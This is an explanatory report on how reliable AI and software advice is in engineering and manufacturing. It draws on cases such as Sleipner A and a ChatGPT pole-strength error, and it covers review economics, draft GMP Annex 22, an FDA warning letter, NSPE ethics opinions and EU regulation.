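There appears to be no published investigation or court ruling that traces a defective manufactured product to wrong advice from an AI design or process tool. The *engineers* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists one incident in which engineers used the AI. In that incident, an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M in a lawsuit reportedly had ChatGPT write much of a report about a deadly explosion. A manufacturing entry, *Incident 30*, is about Tesla's factory robots and a missed production target. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability*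 (2026) describes lawsuits over consumer apps and chatbots, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) discusses a hypothetical disaster that follows an AI recommendation.

Ford has come closest to describing such a case. Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, says in Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* that Ford mistakenly thought feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to reprogram the AI tools. But Poon does not link any particular defect to the tools' advice, and in its own account of how quality improved, Ford (2026) does not blame AI for any defect.

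The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) nonetheless classifies the episode as an AI incident. Software compiled the entry from 11 news articles, labelling seven as reports of an incident and four as background information. It gave different labels to two Bloomberg articles from the same day. Anyone counting AI-related defects from such a database would need to read the articles.

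Errors could also be happening without anyone recording them in a database. If a machinist notices that a recommended tolerance is wrong, the shop may just scrap the part and continue working. An error that nobody notices may be hard to trace later. An investigator may find that a hole was too loose but not learn where the figure came from, because the engineer's name is on the drawing and the tool that suggested the tolerance is not.

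Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events as incidents if they caused harm or could have. By that definition, a wrong tolerance caught at inspection is worth reporting, but a company has little reason to disclose it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that AI advice is safe.

### Steel poles that bent

One amateur project does have a full record, because the builder kept the transcripts. In *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors*, Kiers (2026) describes using ChatGPT in 2023 to plan an obstacle course for a child's birthday party. Kiers wanted to know how hard someone could pull sideways on the top of a 7-foot pole of 1.5-inch steel pipe before it bent.

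A short formula gives the answer for a pole held firmly at its base:

force = yield strength × I ÷ (c × L)

I is the measure of cross-section from the sag formula, here 0.31 in⁴, c is the distance from the pipe's centre to its outer surface, 0.95 inches, and L is the length, 84 inches. With a yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch, the pole starts to bend permanently at about 140 pounds.

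ChatGPT's first answer was 43 pounds, which Kiers rejected as too low. It then switched to a formula for columns buckling under a downward load and got 3,203 pounds. Kiers didn't question that figure, although the formula doesn't apply to a rope pulling a pole sideways. For a thicker pipe, ChatGPT gave 51,857 pounds, which Kiers recognised as absurd. One cause was that ChatGPT had used the pipe's wall thickness instead of its outer radius, which made the result seven times too high. It must have made other mistakes too, since the correct figure for a 7-foot pole of that pipe is about 460 pounds.

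The poles bent almost immediately. Kiers now regards the low answers as roughly right, because the bases were loose and swinging adds to the load. But 43 pounds was less than a third of the textbook value, so it was also a poor answer that happened to err on the safe side. Kiers had no independent figure to check the answers against, so kept the one that sounded reasonable.

This is one person's account of an old model, and Kiers used a newer model, Claude, to help diagnose the errors. Current models can run programs to do the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic with the wrong formula still gives a wrong answer, so the user still has to check that the formula fits the load.

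### Sleipner A: a load underestimated by almost half

Sleipner A produces oil and gas in the North Sea, on a hollow concrete base that stands on the seabed. The first base sank in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991, while the builders were lowering it so that they could float the deck over the top. A wall failed, and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) values the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

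The base was a cluster of 24 large cells, with small triangular gaps, called tricells, where the cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water, which pressed on the walls around them. At the ends of each wall, this pressure produced shear, a force that tends to slide the wall away from its supports.

An engineer can estimate that force by hand:

shear at each end = water pressure × width of wall ÷ 2

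At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on each square metre with about 65 tonnes. A strip of wall 1 metre high and 4 metres wide (a round number for illustration) therefore takes 260 tonnes, and each end has to carry 130 tonnes.

The designers instead used finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into many small blocks, calculates how each one deforms under load, and works out the stresses from the deformations. *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on Sleipner by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, explains that these stresses may not balance the load. Smaller blocks reduce the discrepancy. According to a summary of the investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the Sleipner analysis underestimated the shear by 47%. In the example above, an error of that size would give 69 tonnes instead of 130.

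The wall was supposed to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have held up to 105 metres. The real shear was 1.9 times the calculated value, so the error was larger than the safety margin. Designers of land structures can use larger safety margins, but a concrete base with much thicker walls won't float.

The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that exaggerated how much the surrounding pressure strengthens the wall by squeezing it. Collins and colleagues report that the code's method predicted failure at 120 metres of water, but the wall failed at about 65 metres.

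The steel reinforcement inside the wall was also inadequate. The stirrups, bars that tie a wall's two faces together, stopped just below the place where the wall broke. If they had continued upwards, or if another set of bars had been half a metre longer, the wall could have withstood water about 20 metres deeper. The base would then probably have survived the lowering, though the wall's limit would still have been well short of 105 metres.

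### The checks that missed the wall

The design software assessed several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because their calculated load was too low and their calculated strength too high. An engineer who checks only what a DFM tool flags can likewise miss faults the tool doesn't flag. Sleipner's expensive formal quality assurance also missed the error.

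A hand calculation of the shear would have shown that the computer's figure was about half the correct value. According to NAFEMS, engineers can often predict from experience which sections will be most heavily loaded, so it was feasible to choose the right sections to check by hand.

But the hand calculation might not have been enough. If the engineer had put the correct shear into the code's strength formula, the wall might still have passed, since 120 metres is more than 105. Still, the mismatch with the computer's result would have given the engineer a reason to investigate. A load test on a full-size section of wall would have exposed both errors. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) describes how the builder tested eight sections after the sinking and confirmed the cause.

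The engineers designed the replacement base by hand, with the methods they had used on similar platforms 20 years earlier. Correcting the software would have taken too long, when lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day. By the time new computer results arrived, the whole structure had a hand-calculated design and most of it was standing. It met its deck successfully in April 1993. (The later calculation that came closest to the real failure, at 62 metres of water, was a computer analysis. Collins and Vecchio used software with a more realistic model of how reinforced concrete behaves.)

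Similar mistakes still happen without AI. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house whose designers modelled its brick walls as thin concrete ones to save time. The software treated the walls as stiff beams that helped hold up the floor. As a result, the floor got less than half the steel it needed, and it cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or an independent review. Another report to the same confidential scheme (CROSS, 2026) describes structural design software that contained incorrect data for a steel section.

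Sleipner is a good comparison for an advisory tool that runs a simulation, but a weaker one for a language model answering from memory. An engineer can reveal the fault in a finite element analysis by rerunning it with smaller blocks and watching the shear change. A language model has no blocks to refine, and asking it again may just produce another number, as Kiers found. But a language model often gives its recommendation as a single figure that the engineer has to read and copy, while the critical figure on Sleipner was one among many thousands and nobody had a reason to look at it.

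### The Cozy: the right number for a different plastic

The Cozy Mk IV is a small aircraft that people build from plans. On 18 March 2025, one was approaching Gloucestershire Airport when its pilot opened the throttle at about 500 feet and found that the engine had no power. The aircraft landed short of the runway and hit an antenna array. The pilot had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond repair.

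Investigators from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow that carried air to the engine had softened in the heat and collapsed (AAIB, 2026). A previous owner had fitted it as part of a new fuel system.

The important property is the glass transition temperature, at which a plastic changes from hard and glassy to softer and more flexible. To detect this change, the investigators heated two small samples and measured how much heat they absorbed.

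| Material | Glass transition temperature | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoxy resin specified in the aircraft's plans | 84°C | Specification, after heat treatment of the finished part |
| Plastic the owner believed the elbow was made of | 105°C | The vendor, as the owner understood it |
| Plastic in the actual elbow | 52.8°C and 54.0°C | Laboratory tests after the accident |

The owner had bought the elbow at an American airshow, understanding that it was ABS plastic reinforced with carbon fibre. The owner compared the figures and concluded that a part good to 105°C could replace a resin one good to 84°C, with a margin of 21 degrees. The elbow actually softened at a temperature about 30 degrees below the resin's.

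The investigators did not determine what the plastic was. The measurements are close to those of PLA, a common and cheap printing plastic, but that isn't enough to identify it. So 105°C may have been accurate for carbon-fibre ABS but irrelevant to the part.

Comparing the two temperatures also left out a difference in design. The elbow in the plans has a short aluminium tube that supports its inlet end however hot it gets, but the printed elbow had none.

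The Light Aircraft Association approved the new fuel system without knowing about the elbow, because the owner's parts list omitted it. Had its engineers known, they might have noticed the problem, or they might have accepted the 105°C figure as the owner did. Putting a spare piece of the same print in water at 80°C would have been a surer check. The piece would have become noticeably flexible, whereas plastic that softens at 105°C would have stayed hard. Measuring the elbow's dimensions would have found nothing wrong.

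The modified fuel system had run for 37 hours before the accident, but this did not prove the part was suitable. The investigators think extending the airbrake under the aircraft may have drawn extra hot air over the elbow on the final approach.

An AI tool could have made the owner's mistake by ranking the two materials on temperature alone. But if the tool had correctly recommended carbon-fibre ABS and the seller had supplied something else, a review of the advice would have found no error. Only a test of the part would have revealed the problem. The same is true of the Texas refinery's misplaced steel elbow.

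### When review pays

Reviewing every recommendation thoroughly would use up much of the time the tool saves. A simple rule for deciding is that review pays when:

chance of error × chance that review catches it × loss > cost of review

Suppose 2% of a tool's recommendations contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 70% of them, and a review takes 40 minutes at $90 an hour, or $60. Review then pays if the loss is greater than:

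$60 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70) ≈ $4,300

These values are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the reviewer just rereads the recommendation and catches 10% of errors, the review is worth its cost only when the loss exceeds $30,000. If the tool is wrong 18% of the time, as the rulebook-checking system MCERF was on dimensions, a good review is worth its cost once the loss exceeds about $480.

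The loss is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on when somebody finds the error. The next table uses invented costs for a batch of 200 motor brackets with a wrong hole. The last column multiplies the loss by 2% and 70% to give the average saving from a review.

| When somebody finds the error | Loss | Average saving from a review |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the first bracket | $200 | $2.80 |
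| After machining all 200 | $6,000 | $84 |
| After fitting the motors | $20,000 | $280 |
| After delivering the machines | $100,000 | $1,400 |

A hidden defect costs more because the shop keeps making bad parts, adds good parts and labour to them, and then has to recall them from customers. Even a small chance of this can justify a review. If the first measurement catches the error nine times out of ten and it otherwise goes unnoticed until after delivery, the average loss is $10,180. A review then saves about $143 on average, more than twice its cost, even though most errors would cost only $200.

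The nine-in-ten figure is realistic only if the later check can detect the error. If the tolerance on the drawing itself is too loose, inspection won't catch it, so the engineer should assume one of the larger losses.

Recalls give an idea of how large these costs can be. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a charge of about $570 million for a 2025 recall of nearly 700,000 Ford vehicles, or roughly $800 each. The article does not attribute that recall to AI. At that rate, the cost of a hidden defect in six vehicles would exceed the $4,300 threshold. Ford's veteran engineers now review designs every week, before the drawings reach the factory.

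With $700 million at stake at Sleipner, a $10,000 hand check would have been worthwhile even if it had only a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding a fatal error.

The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting good advice, as the Siemens workers without heatmaps often did. If that happens regularly, the harm belongs on the right-hand side with the reviewer's time. The rule also measures loss only in money. The Cozy's pilot escaped with minor injuries, but losing power at 500 feet can easily kill someone. Engineers shouldn't use the formula to justify skipping a review when a failure could injure people or when professional or legal rules require one.

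## What professional and legal rules require, and what engineers say they check

Some rules require a person to review AI output, however much time or money that takes. The rules for making medicines are about to become unusually specific about this review. Factories that supply medicines to the European market must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which government inspectors enforce. In July 2025, European regulators proposed an addition to GMP on artificial intelligence, *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme through which medicine inspectorates cooperate.

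Annex 22 is not yet in force. The public consultation ended in October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final version by the end of 2026. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors would send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of that year. But EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list early 2027 as the publication date, and the annex was still a draft in early November. The wording may therefore change, perhaps on how far a factory may use language models, which matters most here.

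### Which models the draft allows

The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It requires models in these uses to be static, so they can't keep learning while the factory uses them, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

An image classifier that looks for cracked vials can meet both conditions if its developers freeze it after training. An optimiser that updates its predictions after every batch fails the first condition because it changes during use. Language models usually fail the second because the same input can produce different outputs. The draft also excludes language models by name, so switching off a model's randomness might not exempt it from the ban.

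A deterministic model can still be wrong. A frozen classifier that mistakes a certain kind of crack for a reflection will do so every time. But if testers find the fault, they know it will persist, and even if they miss it, they can at least rely on the error rate they measured.

The ban applies even when a person approves the output, because the draft covers models that only provide input to a human decision. A factory probably couldn't use a language model to recommend the pressure for a tablet press, for example, even if an engineer approved every value. In non-critical work, a factory may use language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

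This is stricter than anything that applies to an ordinary machine shop, and regulators are reconsidering it. Industry associations asked EMA to allow language models in critical uses under a risk-based framework. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a two-day workshop that the agency held in mid-2026 on possible safeguards. The agency asked experts, among other things, whether human oversight is sufficient and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards and oversight.

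Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains why the draft's other controls would be hard to apply to a language model:

- The factory must test a model on data that played no part in its training, but a buyer can't inspect what a commercial language model was trained on.
- Software must record which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can write an explanation, but the explanation is just more output.
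- A model should be able to return "undecided" when its confidence is low. A language model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false.
- Any change to the model has to go through change control, but a vendor may update a hosted model without the factory noticing.

A factory could solve the last problem by running an open model on its own computers and never updating it. The other three problems would remain, and they are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that a language model would make more mistakes than the people now doing the work.

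### The reviewer as part of the process

Two clauses in the draft deal with human review. If a factory tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must write down that person's responsibilities, and it must monitor their training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under the second clause, the factory must keep records of the reviews, and someone may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and on how well the factory has tested the model.

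So human review can replace some testing of the model, but then the factory has to produce evidence about the reviewer, and an approval button would not be enough. But the draft doesn't require the reviewer to use evidence other than the model's own output, so "review" could mean rereading the recommendation, without the independent measurement that "test" suggests.

A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows how careful approval can still fail. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every proposal, and each looked reasonable. No one noticed that one site never had a high-risk event until the company compared several months of results.

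That site packaged medicines, but the model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile ones. It relied on familiar words such as "sterile" and gave events a low or medium rating when those words were missing, even though some should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal assessment before the tool is used at a site it wasn't trained on.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the same thing could easily happen with cutting data. An AI system trained on a shop's aluminium jobs might recommend slightly wrong feed rates for every stainless steel part. A machinist who sees one recommendation at a time would have little reason to object, but a chart of tool life by material would show the problem.

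The draft also requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If inspectors find 90% of cracked vials, a model that finds 85% can't replace them. A company can apply this rule only if it has measured how well its people perform, and Drapeau writes that most organisations never have. That claim is based on experience rather than a survey, but it is believable because measuring human errors requires finding the ones that people missed.

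### Existing law already requires review

American regulators are already applying existing rules to the use of AI. On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a drug manufacturer in Michigan. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that staff apparently used these documents without further review, and that the company has since stopped making drugs.

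The FDA relied on an older rule that requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject its specifications and procedures. The rule applies whether an employee or a language model wrote the draft. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

Investigators also asked why the company had sold products without first validating the process, which means showing that it reliably makes what it should. According to Bioprocess Online (2026), the company answered that it didn't know this was a legal requirement because its AI tool had never flagged it. A reviewer who read every generated document closely could still have missed the problem, because none of them mentioned validation. Catching it required comparing the documents with the regulations.

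### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer who puts a professional seal on a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it, which means personally controlling the engineering work and answering for it. The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied this idea to AI in its opinion on Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

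In the case, a client hired an environmental engineer, Engineer A, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater equipment at a site. Engineer A was technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. So Engineer A had AI software draft the report and used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce the plans.

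Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing the main facts with professional literature, but only skimmed the plans. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board did not object to the use of AI itself. It considered the report acceptable in one respect, because Engineer A understood the subject and had checked the text properly. But Engineer A had also put the client's private information into the software without permission, which was unethical. Engineer A was also at fault for sealing the plans without having kept responsible charge of them. The board found no general duty to tell a client about the use of AI unless the contract requires it, so it treated AI much like other design software.

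This follows the board's earlier opinions on software. In Case 98-3, a chemical engineer with no experience designing buildings bought a CD-ROM that promised to make it easy, and began offering to design them. The board found this unethical because the engineer was not competent to judge the software's output. An engineer who asks a language model for an answer in an unfamiliar field is in a similar position, even if they read the answer carefully.

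It is less clear how much involvement responsible charge requires. NSPE's policy is that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design, does not qualify. An engineer who asks a tool about one tolerance is still designing the part. But on a strict reading of the policy, an engineer who checks a complete design from an AI tool is not in responsible charge, however good the check is. The board did not have to settle this, because Engineer A checked the plans poorly.

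The opinion has limited direct effect on manufacturing. NSPE's board gives ethical guidance, while state licensing boards enforce the law. Most states also let engineers employed by manufacturers design products without a licence, so many of the people who use the tools described in earlier sections never seal anything. Their employers usually decide who must check a drawing.

The draft Annex 22 would have a factory monitor its reviewers while they work. Responsible charge, by contrast, makes a named engineer answerable but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors that engineer catches. In Case 24-02, the weakness of the review was discovered only because the client read the plans.

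### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list, which includes recruitment and the monitoring of workers, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws. The list does not include advice on materials, tolerances or cutting data, but it could cover a tool that also rated individual machinists' performance.

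An advisory design tool is not normally a safety component either, because it stays on the engineer's computer and does not become part of the bracket or the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The explanation excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation, as well as quality control unrelated to safety.

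The amendment to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and delayed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for safety components apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines and their safety components, including software that performs a safety function. It could cover a camera system that stops a robot when someone walks too close, but it would not cover software that recommends a feed rate to a programmer. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, explains that this takes AI in machinery out of the Act's technical obligations, and *What the Omnibus changed outside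 the AI Act* describes it as a shift to regulation by sector.

These categories depend on what a tool is for, so they are a poor guide to how much harm its advice can do. If a tool recommends steel that is too thin for a machine guard, someone could lose a hand, yet the tool would probably still count as user assistance. By law, whoever builds the machine must assess its risks and show that it, including the guard, meets the safety requirements. The builder can't pass that duty to the software vendor.

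For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires human oversight that takes account of people's tendency to over-rely on AI recommendations. Companies that use ordinary advisory tools have a much lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. A training course might satisfy this duty even if it doesn't test whether staff can spot a wrong tolerance.

### What engineers report

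In practice, most manufacturers decide for themselves how engineers check AI advice. It is hard to find surveys in which engineering societies ask members how they check AI output and what errors they have caught.

Software engineers generally verify what language models give them, according to one of the studies described earlier, but they can often do this by running the code. An engineer who gets a cutting speed from a model may have to wear out a few cutters to test it, so the habit of checking could be harder to keep up in a machine shop.

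The European Medicines Agency's June minutes include a survey from a field less closely related to manufacturing, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. In the early results, regulators and companies considered human oversight the most critical topic for new AI guidance to cover. This shows concern about human review, but not how anyone carries it out.

### Why saying one checks is weak evidence

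Engineer A could truthfully have said in a survey that they reviewed both the report and the plans. An engineer who recalculated a load from the drawing and one who only reread the recommendation could both answer yes when asked whether they checked.

People also can't report the errors they missed. An engineer who caught two wrong alloys this year will remember them and may reasonably feel careful, but won't know how many others they missed. What people say about trust has not predicted their behaviour well either. For example, the experienced gear designer objected to a tool making decisions and then took its top recommendation.

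Review records have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. If a company's log shows 500 recommendations reviewed and 5 corrected, the tool may have made 5 errors and the reviewers found them all, or it may have made 50 and they found one in ten.

A company can tell the difference by planting errors. It mixes some recommendations that it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's normal work, and then calculates:

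catch rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors

Drapeau proposes a similar test for medicine makers, which checks whether a reviewer can find an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. For a machine shop, the planted errors might be a tolerance ten times too loose, a cutting speed for annealed steel applied to hardened steel, and a thread missing from the process plan. The shop has to remove them all before anyone cuts metal.

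A test with only a few planted errors is weak evidence of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who normally catches only 55% of errors still has about a 5% chance of finding all five planted errors. The table shows the lowest catch rate that would still give a reviewer a 5% chance of a perfect score.

| Planted errors, all found | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
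| 50 | 94% |

The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Someone who finds every loose tolerance may never notice a missing heat treatment. Reviewers may also be more alert if they know they are being tested, so the company should tell them that it sometimes plants errors, but not when it does.

Drapeau argues that a reviewer's qualification should cover one system, one version and one task, and that the company should reassess it when any of these changes. That would be a heavy burden for a shop whose vendor updates its software every month. A shorter test on the costliest kinds of error after each major update is more realistic.
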